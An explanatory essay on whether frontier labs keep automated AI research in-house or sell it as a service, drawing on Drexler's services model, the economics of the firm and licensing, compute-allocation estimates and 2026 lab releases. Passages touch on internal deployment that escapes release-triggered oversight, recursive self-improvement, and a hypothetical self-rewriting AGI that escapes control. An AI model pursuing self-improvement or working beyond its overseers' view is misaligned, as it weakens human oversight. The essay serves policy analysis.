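# Will automated AI research stay inside the leading labs or be sold as a service?

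## What are the two ways of organising automated AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence to build better artificial intelligence. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have used their own models this way for several years, at first for snippets of code and more recently for whole experiments. A lab that owns such a system can run many copies of it to develop its own next model, or it can sell the system's work to other firms, much as it already sells a chatbot. The large labs do some of both, and the balance affects how far one company can pull ahead and who else can take part.

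### What AI researchers do, and what it means to automate it

Most AI research consists of testing ideas, and having them is only a small part of the work. For example, if a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order, someone has to design a test, write the code, find computer time, run the experiment, notice that the first result came from a bug, run it again, and decide whether the answer justifies a much larger run.

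*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between the two main jobs in a lab. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and choose which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs from crashing, look for bugs and build the datasets. The paper also ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a whole research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, divides the work into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

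Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" to mean any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, from a simple coding assistant to a lab with no human staff. An automated AI researcher is, more narrowly, an AI system that does a substantial part of the work of designing, running and interpreting AI experiments.

Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to take over engineering before the generation of ideas, and that is roughly what has happened. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, while large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, though none of the work ran with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news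 report on Anthropic's own figures. Claude models did the grading, which is a reason for caution about the 26% figure. It is less of a reason to doubt the rise from under 1% in February, since a lenient grader would presumably have inflated the February figure too.

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written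 the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of commercial size. A company can start another group of these agents whenever it has spare computers, which it can't do with a human research team, so it matters a great deal who is able to start them.

### Many copies inside one lab

In the inward-looking pattern, a lab trains a capable model and uses it to work on the next one. If the new model is a better researcher, it takes over the job and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form it would need no human involvement. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached that stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

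Keeping automated research in-house is attractive because of the scale it could reach. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, when the income from selling access might be small compared with what the company could achieve by using the systems itself. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a similar goal, an automated "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

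An AI researcher may also be more useful inside the lab than the same model would be outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies give their customers little access to sensitive data or infrastructure. An internal system could read the lab's whole codebase and the records of its failed experiments, launch training runs, and perhaps change the code that will train its successor. Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know very little about which of these permissions labs grant, and much of this is therefore conjecture about what a sensible lab would want.

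The practice is usually called internal deployment, but writers disagree about what the term covers. Stix and colleagues reserve it for systems available "exclusively" to the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that a lab sells to the public and also trusts with its most sensitive work. They count a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for AI research, generating training data, testing other models or similar jobs that shape what the lab builds. Their definition suits this question better because a lab can sell a model and still use it for research. Here, internal deployment therefore means a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not anyone outside can use the model.

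### Research sold to many firms

One way to organise automated AI research is to sell it to outsiders as a service. A customer describes a problem, an agent works on it using the seller's computers, and the customer pays for the work and keeps the answer. The customer might be a drug company, a university group, a start-up training a small specialised model, or a rival lab. Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model describes a world organised largely this way, where advanced AI is a growing range of services that perform tasks instead of one unified agent.

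The customer faces what economists call a make-or-buy decision, a firm's choice between doing something itself and buying it in a market. Car makers face this choice over brakes, and labs face it over experiments. The lab that would sell the research has to decide whether a day of its system's work is worth more used in-house or sold.

Neither pattern exists in a pure form. Safe Superintelligence probably comes closest to keeping the research entirely in-house. When it launched in 2024, the company said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so it would have nothing to sell until it built one. It is hard to imagine the opposite case, a lab that sells a first-rate research service but forbids its own staff to use it.

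### Four things that can spread or stay put

Talk of AI "spreading" runs together several things that a lab can hand over separately.

Access to a model is the ability to send it requests and get its output back. The seller can meter, monitor and withdraw that access. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US government directive, only days after unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run and modify it. If a lab lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight, and the lab can't take it back.

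Methods are the training code, ways of preparing data, techniques that keep large training runs stable, and a lot of unwritten know-how about what doesn't work. Results are what the research produces, such as a faster algorithm, a negative finding or a new model.

| What the lab does | Access | Weights | Methods | Results of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its AI researcher for itself | No | No | No | Reach outsiders only through later products |
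| Sells a research service | Yes, for a fee | No | No | Go to the customer |
| Releases an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Only if it publishes them too | Go to whoever runs the model |
| Publishes a paper on its agents' findings | No | No | In part | Yes |

Anthropic does what the second and fourth rows describe. It sells access to Claude and published the weak-supervisor experiment, but as of July 2026 it had "so far refused to release any open weight models" (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

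The columns are less separate than the table suggests. With enough access to a lab's model, a rival can train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation, and acquire part of the original's ability without having its weights. Staff change employers and take methods with them. Competitors learn from published results which directions are worth pursuing. Spillover is knowledge that reaches rivals without anyone selling it to them, through these routes or through imitation or theft. Even a lab that sold nothing would have some spillover.

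### The mixed cases

Most of what labs have actually done lies between the two patterns, and it takes three main forms.

The most common arrangement is release after a lag. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public could use it, and its Voice Engine for more than a year. OpenAI spent part of the Voice Engine delay on safety research, so a long lag does not prove that a lab is hoarding a model. The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside the lab and its availability to customers, whereas the internal–public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a lab uses itself and the best one outsiders can use. The same six-month lag produces a larger gap when progress is faster. Toner and colleagues list the gap among the signs worth watching, since a company whose advantage rests on automated research has a reason to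 keep its best model to itself for longer. One possible measure of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

A lab can also release a model only to selected partners, though the lab doesn't always choose them. In June 2026, O'Brien reports, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both companies were worried about hacking, not about losing a research lead. OpenAI said it did not want such government vetting to become the long-term default.

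A lab can also release a model with some uses blocked, and the clearest example blocks some AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published at the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the two as one set of weights in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with certain safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are programs that detect particular kinds of request. They check for dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts at distillation, and for work that would accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest models or designing AI chips. Anthropic's own apps send any request that triggers a classifier to an older, weaker model and notify the user.

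Anthropic says the block on AI development is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, and that the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and a heading in the same document calls the first version of the block "competitive use safeguards". Safety and commercial interest both favour this policy, so outsiders can't infer from it which mattered more to Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before the launch, while the general public got a version that would not help them build a frontier model. Anthropic continued the two-form release in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

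### Leads, and what may come of them

A lab's lead is the gap between it and its closest rival, measured either in capability or in the months the rival would need to catch up. People disagree about whether automated research lengthens leads faster than spillovers can shorten them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. Between these extremes, a leader could be rich and influential but still have to bargain.

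If a lab uses its automated researchers only internally, their work adds to that lab's progress, and outsiders may see little of it until a new model is released. If the lab sells their work as a service, it adds to the progress of every buyer, including careless and malicious ones, and earns the lab money for more computers. This choice therefore affects how far ahead the leaders get and how many organisations can keep competing. It also affects who can notice when a system misbehaves, and whether a law that applies only once a model is on sale takes effect early enough to matter.

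## Why did the Comprehensive AI Services model expect research automation to spread?

The idea of AI research as a collection of services comes largely from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected that AI could come to improve AI very quickly through ordinary research and development. He was arguing against the view that a single self-rewriting agent would drive this progress. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that machines better than humans at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By the 2010s, people who worried about this often pictured an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with goals of its own that would keep rewriting itself until nobody could control it.

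Drexler gives a shorter and much less definite answer to the separate question of whether research automation would happen inside one company, and some early readers inferred the rest themselves.

### From tasks to services

The argument in Drexler's report has four steps:

1. AI research consists of many different tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. The tasks are "loosely coupled", so a system can do one of them well without being able to do the others.
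2. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, and it will do so piece by piece. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and better learning rules, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.
3. Each automated task speeds up some of the others. A better training algorithm helps produce a better design tool, which helps produce the next training algorithm. The technology as a whole improves recursively, although no single system modifies itself.
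4. Making a new AI service is also a task, so it can become a service too. Someone with a job that no existing system can do asks for a new system that can. A collection of services that can extend itself to any job is, taken together, generally intelligent. The "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) therefore means much the same as the "general" in AGI.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Anyone who thinks some kinds of research judgement will resist automation can reject that step's premise, and with it the conclusion about full automation. Drexler's partial answer was that automation doesn't have to be full to have a large effect. If people still supply the ideas but machines build and test them much faster, progress speeds up anyway.

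Drexler's main argument against the self-rewriting agent was that AI services would come first. A system that could redesign itself would first have to be good at AI development. Its makers would already have weaker versions, which they would naturally use for ordinary development jobs. By the time anyone could build the agent, these services would already do most of the work it was meant to do. Drexler also thought the agent only looked simpler than a collection of services. It would need all the same abilities, and combining them in one opaque system would make them harder to test without making them easier to build.

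None of the four steps involves a second company. One lab could own all the programs, including those that develop training algorithms and build benchmarks, and connect them in its own data centre. Drexler separated basic AI research, where the fast loop runs, from the applications that people use, to show that human supervision of applications need not slow the research down. But a lab that runs the loop in private and sells only what comes out of it would also fit this description.

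### What Drexler said about firms

Drexler defined services as "tasks performed to serve a client" and allowed the client to be another program, which is how software engineers use the word. A service in this sense need not be sold. For example, a lab's training system uses a service when it requests a batch of cleaned data from another of the lab's programs.

Drexler does discuss commerce in places, noting that cloud computing companies "actively promote the concept of 'AI as a service' to other corporations". But he was describing the market for services like image recognition, which isn't evidence of whether a lab would sell the tools it uses to build its next model.

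Two short chapters near the end address the question more directly, and they suggest different answers. In the first, Drexler expected AI research capacity to be "distributed widely, beyond any 'box'", a reference to an old thought experiment in which people confine a dangerous AI system and question it from outside. He doubted that one system would ever outweigh everything outside its box because AI was so varied, already including vision, speech, translation and much else. That is a reasonable argument about a single system, but it is much weaker when applied to a single company, which can run thousands of different systems. Drexler also wrote in this chapter that access to large-scale computing would be critical to staying competitive, which favours companies that can afford it.

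According to the next chapter's heading, research automation is "compatible with both strong and weak centralization". AI research in 2019 was spread across many companies and universities, and Drexler thought it could stay that way. But he thought automation would probably increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources. If progress became very fast and depended on such tools, wide gaps could open between competitors, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader". In an earlier chapter, Drexler allows that the leader could be far ahead of second place and might gain a decisive strategic advantage as a result. How wide the gaps get depends partly on whether advances come in many small pieces or a few big ones, a question the economist Robin Hanson raised in response to the report.

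The best-known argument for a world of AI services includes a version of the hoarding scenario. Drexler expected automation to spread across tasks and systems. He thought wide spread across organisations was possible and perhaps likely, but did not claim that the model required it. Governments might even have a choice. They could prefer concentration because it is easier to control, or prefer to divide complementary abilities among organisations so that each depends on the others and can see what they are doing.

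The strongest economic reason to expect wide access is that costs per user fall as more people use a system, which Drexler showed in a chapter about self-driving cars. A human driver learns mostly from personal experience, but a fleet of cars can pool what it learns. With N cars, the developer gathers experience N times as fast, and a range of costs per car fall to 1/N of what they would be for a car that learned alone. As an invented example, if a system cost $100 million to train, a thousand customers would each have to pay $100,000 to cover that, while a million would each pay only $100.

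This gives a developer a good reason to sell as widely as possible. It also puts a small competitor at a disadvantage, because it has fewer customers to share the cost and less experience to learn from. The likely result is a few producers and many users, which fits neither of the pure patterns.

### What early readers added

The report is hard to read. Drexler wrote it as a series of separate documents over about two years, and Alexander (2019) complained in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* that its claims "start sounding the same after a while". Many people probably learned of the argument from a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). Shah had read the report three or four times before summarizing it, and later admitted having had a lot of trouble understanding it.

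Shah used "service" to mean any AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources. This definition doesn't include clients or payment, but in the discussion that followed, people soon began to talk as if anyone would be able to rent these services. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked why someone wouldn't "hire a bunch of AI services" to design an AGI as soon as they could. Dai also worried that in such a world it would be hard to limit access to the lower-level services from which people could build dangerous things.

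Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler imagined something more restricted, in which senior decision-makers would have powerful planning services and would probably keep others from using them. For this to be safe, fairly responsible organisations would have to develop the services well before anyone else had something equally powerful. McCluskey found that plausible but called it "one of the weakest parts" of the analysis, and also wondered whether members of the public could assemble a dangerous agent from the services on sale. A robot car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover didn't sound dangerous together, but McCluskey wanted a better argument than a few minutes' search that had found no risks.

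These are good questions about a market in AI services, but the idea of such a market came partly from readers. That assumption was easy to make in 2019, when most AI that people had heard of was a product they could use.

Shah's main objection, which has held up well, was that integrated systems would gradually replace separate services as computing power, data and model size grew. Shah based this on the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole job instead of assembling it from separately built parts. It had already become the dominant approach in computer vision and language processing. Shah still expected separate services to come first, because they need less computing power. In an emailed reply that Shah posted with permission, Drexler said the integrated agent seems more efficient only because its mechanism is hidden.

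A less prominent comment came closer to what happened next. It described a single language-modelling service shared by text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation program. Each would send its errors back to improve the shared model. Shah agreed that this was possible, but thought the shared model would become harder and harder for people to interpret.

### Large language models as a test

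Drexler's report came out one month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Four years later, Drexler reviewed the report and judged that its abstract picture of AI development fitted reality quite well, although the technology looked nothing like what he had expected.

The first three steps of this argument seem to hold. AI research has become automated piece by piece, with engineering ahead of the choice of research goals, and this hasn't required an agent that rewrites itself. In Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment, for example, the agents worked on a problem that people had set. Such work improves AI through a development process, much as Drexler described. But one company can own that whole process even when it is spread over many agents and tasks.

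The model's premise that AI systems would be specialised turned out to be wrong. Drexler had doubted that one system could usefully cover the whole range of human knowledge, and expected different jobs to need substantially different systems. One general model now translates, writes code, answers medical questions and helps with research. Drexler later argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with extra training or a well-written prompt. This is true and preserves much of the Comprehensive AI Services model, but accepting it also means conceding much of Shah's point. Drexler accepted that language models had significantly weakened the argument that an all-purpose system would be too complicated to build. He still saw less need for general agents than others did, but by then thought that people would probably build them.

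The failure of this premise probably helped research automation spread. With narrow tools, a lab could have sold its translator and kept its program for designing networks to itself, and the translator's customers would still have received everything they paid for. Drexler saw little reason for a translation service to be able to develop AI, but in a general model the same weights can translate a contract and find the bug in a training run. A lab that wants to sell only the first ability has to block the second deliberately, as Anthropic did for some frontier development work when it released Claude Fable 5.

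By Drexler's figures, a machine that cost $150,000 in 2017 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training one of the best translation systems of the time took about 10²¹ operations, or roughly twelve days on that machine. A university department could afford this, which helps explain why a decentralised field looked normal. The leading general models of 2026 need large data centres that only a few companies can pay for. Shah had defended the CAIS model as more likely than any one rival scenario because it mostly extended existing trends. One of those trends was the wide distribution of research capacity, which did not last at the frontier.

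The arithmetic from the chapter on cars proved much more accurate. A few companies pay enormous training costs and recover them from many customers, so production is concentrated while access is broad. Drexler's later review does not discuss this. It skips chapters 26 to 37, including both chapters on who would hold research capacity.

The car comparison is a poor guide in one respect, because a customer who buys automated AI research may use it to build a competing model. Tesla doesn't face this risk when it sells another car, since nobody uses a Tesla to design a better one. A lab has to weigh the potential loss against the saving from sharing training costs. Labs already refuse to sell some research help, even though another customer would lower the cost for everyone else.

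## When does a lab gain more by selling automated research than by keeping it?

A lab that sells the work of its automated researchers earns money but has less computing power left for its own research, and it may also help a competitor. Economists have studied similar trade-offs since the 1930s, at first to explain why companies exist and later to explain why some license their inventions. Most of these ideas apply fairly well to AI research.

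### Why firms do some work themselves

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies organise production themselves when they could hire each worker by the task and buy every half-finished part at the market price. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because someone has to find out the prices, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each deal. A company avoids some of these transaction costs, as economists now call them, by having a manager tell people what to do. But managing gets harder as the company grows, so it expands until organising one more job in-house would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

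The ordinary costs of making a deal are unlikely to keep automated research in-house. Coase pointed out that the longer a contract lasts, the less the buyer can specify in advance, and that this matters more for services than for goods. This is a reason to employ human researchers rather than contract for their work, since people running experiments rarely know what they will need a few days later. But a customer of an AI research service can also decide as it goes along. It pays for however much work the agent does and gives new instructions as results come in, without negotiating a new contract for each experiment.

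Problems are more likely to arise after the deal. Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's ideas from the 1970s onwards, studied companies whose investments are useful to only one trading partner. If a supplier builds a machine that can only make one car maker's brakes, the car maker can later demand a lower price, because the supplier has no other buyer. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects it may merge with the car maker or never build the machine. A start-up that spends a year fitting its data, code and working habits to one lab's agent runs the same risk, because the lab could raise the price or replace the model with one that behaves differently.

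Labs depend on their customers too. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes billions of dollars for computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. Still, a lab can use unsold computer time for its own research, which leaves it much better off than a manufacturer with a machine for making brakes that nobody wants.

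In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, since no contract can cover every event. They argued that this right, which they called residual control, should go to the side whose investment matters more, because people invest less when someone else can spoil the result. A lab that sells access to a model keeps the weights and therefore keeps residual control. A customer planning to build a lot on top of a model may therefore prefer an open-weight one, even if it is somewhat weaker.

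### Selling knowledge, sometimes to a rival

Knowledge is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A lab that found a cheaper way to train models would face this problem if it tried to sell the finding. Selling the work of the agent that made the finding is easier, because customers can try the agent on a small job and judge the results without learning how the lab built it.

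In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece asked why inventors so often lose out to imitators. It depends partly on how easy the invention is to copy and partly on who owns the other things needed to make money from it, such as factories and sales networks, which Teece called complementary assets. In frontier AI the most important one is probably computing power. A university group that buys research help and discovers a better training method lacks the computing power to build a frontier model with it, so selling to that group carries little risk for a lab. Selling to Meta is riskier because Meta has enormous data centres and its own frontier programme, yet Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, according to Liberty's newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (2026).

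Licensing technology to a rival has two opposing effects on a company's profit, according to Arora and Fosfuri's *Licensing the Market for Technology* (a 1999 working paper that became a journal article in 2003). The company collects money from the new producer, which the paper calls the revenue effect, but loses profit to the added competition, which it calls rent dissipation. Suppose each company earns π(N) when there are N of them, and the licensor can take all of the newcomer's profit as a fee. The licensor then gains 2π(N + 1) − π(N) from granting one licence.

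Some invented figures show why the number of competitors matters. Suppose a sole producer earns 100, two producers earn 44 each, three earn 25 each, and four earn 16 each, and that a licensor collects everything its licensee earns. A sole producer would lose by licensing, because it would end up with 2 × 44 = 88. But if there are already two producers, one that licenses gets 2 × 25 = 50 instead of 44, because the other producer bears part of the loss from the added competition. The other producer's income falls to 25, which it can raise to 2 × 16 = 32 by licensing as well. Both end up with 32, less than the 44 each would have earned if neither had licensed.

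Several labs are now close to the frontier, so if one refuses to sell research help to an ambitious start-up, another may sell it instead. The lab that refused will then face the stronger competitor without having earned anything from the sale. The labs would make more money if they all agreed not to sell this help, and Arora and Fosfuri note that technology owners have this incentive to collude. When labs propose to hold back models together for safety reasons, the proposal may therefore be sincere and also increase their profits.

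Arora and Fosfuri also found that, other things being equal, research laboratories license more than large producers do, because they have fewer sales of their own to lose. An AI lab that sells only access to its models is in a similar position. It has more to lose once it also sells coding tools, design software and office assistants, because many of its customers are then also its competitors.

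### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power. If it uses x units for its own research, that research is worth 10√x. The square root means that each extra unit adds less than the one before: the first adds 10 and the hundredth only about 0.5. Every unit the lab sells to customers earns 1. Its total gain is

10√x + (100 − x)

Keeping everything gives the lab 100, and so does selling everything. It can do better by keeping units only while each one adds more to research than a customer would pay for it. One more unit of research adds about 5/√x (the derivative of 10√x), which falls to 1, the price of a unit, when x is 25. The lab therefore keeps 25 units and sells 75, for a total of 50 from research + 75 from sales = 125.

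If each sold unit helps the lab's rivals and reduces its later profit by 0.5, a sale is worth only 0.5 to the lab. Setting 5/√x equal to 0.5 gives x = 100, so the lab keeps everything and its total falls to 100. Each sale would still have brought in twice as much as it cost in later profit, so selling would look profitable to a manager who ignored the value of the lab's own research.

Customers also provide useful feedback by showing where the system fails and which tasks people will pay for. If that feedback is worth 0.2 per unit sold, each sale is worth 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the lab keeps about 51 units. Now suppose the lab can refuse to sell to rivals without losing sales, because other customers will buy just as much at the same price. The 0.5 harm disappears, so the lab goes back to keeping 25 units and selling 75 if we ignore feedback, or keeps about 17 if we include it.

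| Situation | Value of a sold unit | Kept | Sold | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales do no harm | 1.0 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| Sales help rivals | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sales help rivals but bring feedback | 0.7 | 51 | 49 | 106 |
| Lab refuses rivals, no feedback | 1.0 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| Lab refuses rivals and gets feedback | 1.2 | 17 | 83 | 141 |

If p is the value of a sold unit, the lab keeps 25/p² units, up to its limit of 100. Halving p quadruples the amount it keeps, up to that limit. Without any feedback, a lab that estimates the harm from each sale at 0.3 would keep about half its computing power, while one that estimates it at 0.5 would sell nothing. Nobody can measure this harm precisely, so two well-run labs could behave very differently just because their estimates differ.

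The example leaves out that the price would normally fall as the lab sold more, and that one sale to a strong rival could do more damage than a thousand sales to drug companies. The harm also depends on what the rival could buy elsewhere. If another lab sells an equally good service, refusing to sell to the rival prevents almost none of that harm.

Selling to everyone except rivals is also hard. A rival can buy through another company. If a lab instead blocks certain uses, as Anthropic does for some AI development work, it turns away other customers too. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, complained in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that customers can't use the public model to make AI systems run more efficiently.

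Labs are also supposed to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states that the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty could justify either withholding a profitable model or sharing it.

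### What the customer gives away

With automated research, the buyer rather than the seller faces Arrow's problem. To get useful work from an agent, the buyer has to reveal the question, and often the data, the half-written code and the approaches that have already failed. The question can be most of the value in research, because once someone knows where to look, a large team of agents may need only a few days to find the answer.

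A company that buys automated research from a lab may have to share its secrets with a potential competitor. Businesses already share secrets with outsiders, and Coase remarked that every business buys the services of "a host of advisers". But a law firm that learns about a client's new drug won't start making drugs, whereas a lab with thousands of automated researchers could start working on the client's problem the same day. If the problem is in AI research, the lab may already have been working on it.

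Two disputes in 2026 centered on this fear. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company said those prompts could not have influenced its model.

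The other dispute involved Anthropic, which announced the same month that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot read them.

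Neither case proves that a lab took a customer's idea. Scientists have long made the same discoveries at about the same time, and this may happen more often when everyone gets suggestions from similar models. But a customer can't easily check, because the lab holds the records. If an idea is worth $10 million and its owner sees even a 2% chance that the lab will use it, the expected loss is $200,000, about eleven times what Anthropic spent on computing for its weak-supervisor experiment.

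A lab can reassure customers by promising not to train on their work, keeping its own researchers away from it, or letting an auditor inspect the logs. Each of these measures reduces what the lab learns from its customers. The 0.2 of feedback in the example comes partly from the access that makes customers nervous, so a lab may have to give up some of that feedback to keep selling to people with valuable ideas.

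### How labs divide their computing power

The best available figures on how labs divide their computing power are outside estimates. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a leading lab uses about 50% for research, such as testing new designs and mixtures of training data. Another 10% goes to developing models and 40% to inference (running finished models). He said the final training run for a model like Claude Mythos used less than 200 megawatts at a time, when the company had several gigawatts in total.

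AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes estimates from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

The two estimates may agree, despite looking different. If 40% of computing power runs finished models, and Anthropic's own staff and agents use a third of that, customers get about 27% of the total and the company gets the other 73%. This assumes that usage is roughly proportional to computing power and that Dylan Patel's general figures fit Anthropic.

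Dylan Patel also estimated that a megawatt of computing costs a lab $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt used to serve customers. The company's accounts make this plausible. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If 40% of that spending went on inference, revenue was about 4.5 times the cost of inference.

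Labs are therefore passing up a great deal of revenue to do research. Dylan Patel believes that research has also been getting a growing share of Anthropic's new computers. In the worked example, a lab that doubled its computing power to 200 units would still keep only 25 for research, so research's share would fall. The actual shift towards research suggests that labs think its value is rising quickly.

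### Will labs stop releasing their best models?

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks this trend will end with labs keeping their best models to themselves. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that as progress speeds up, labs will lose more and gain less by releasing a model.

Before selling a model, a lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for jobs like designing slides, which are of no use in AI research. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular once each new model threatens another group of office workers, and governments might respond by cracking down. Research kept inside the lab would attract less attention. A lab that expects to make far more money by reaching superintelligence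 first also has less reason to care about this year's sales. Patel thinks of the labs as companies working on recursive self-improvement that "happen to be serving users on the way".

Some evidence supports this. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote that the GPT-6 Astra model "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", according to Liberty. It had raised productivity so much that the team moved some of its plans forward by six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share filing as describing "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan. In the worked example, if research became twice as valuable, the lab would keep all 100 units even if selling did it no harm.

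Safety is also giving labs more reason to keep models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases that claim on more than two dozen sources. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones. Coase observed in 1937 that a sales tax encourages companies to do more for themselves, because it applies to trade between firms but not to the same work inside one. A safety rule that applies only when a lab releases a model likewise encourages the lab to keep the model for its own use. Patel wants to remove that incentive by requiring labs to release a model before they use it to build the next one.

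The main weakness of the argument for keeping automated research in-house is that selling pays for the research. By Dylan Patel's figures, a megawatt of computing used to serve customers for a year can earn enough to pay for three to five more, before salaries and other costs. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that labs that withhold their best models will earn less from each megawatt and find it harder to outbid others for new computers. A lab that stopped selling could have more research capacity this year but much less the next.

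Anthropic's commitments make this a practical worry. Its revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

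Investors could cover the lost income for a while. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue, and Safe Superintelligence raised money without anything to sell. But a company preparing to go public would find it awkward to announce that it was giving up most of its income.

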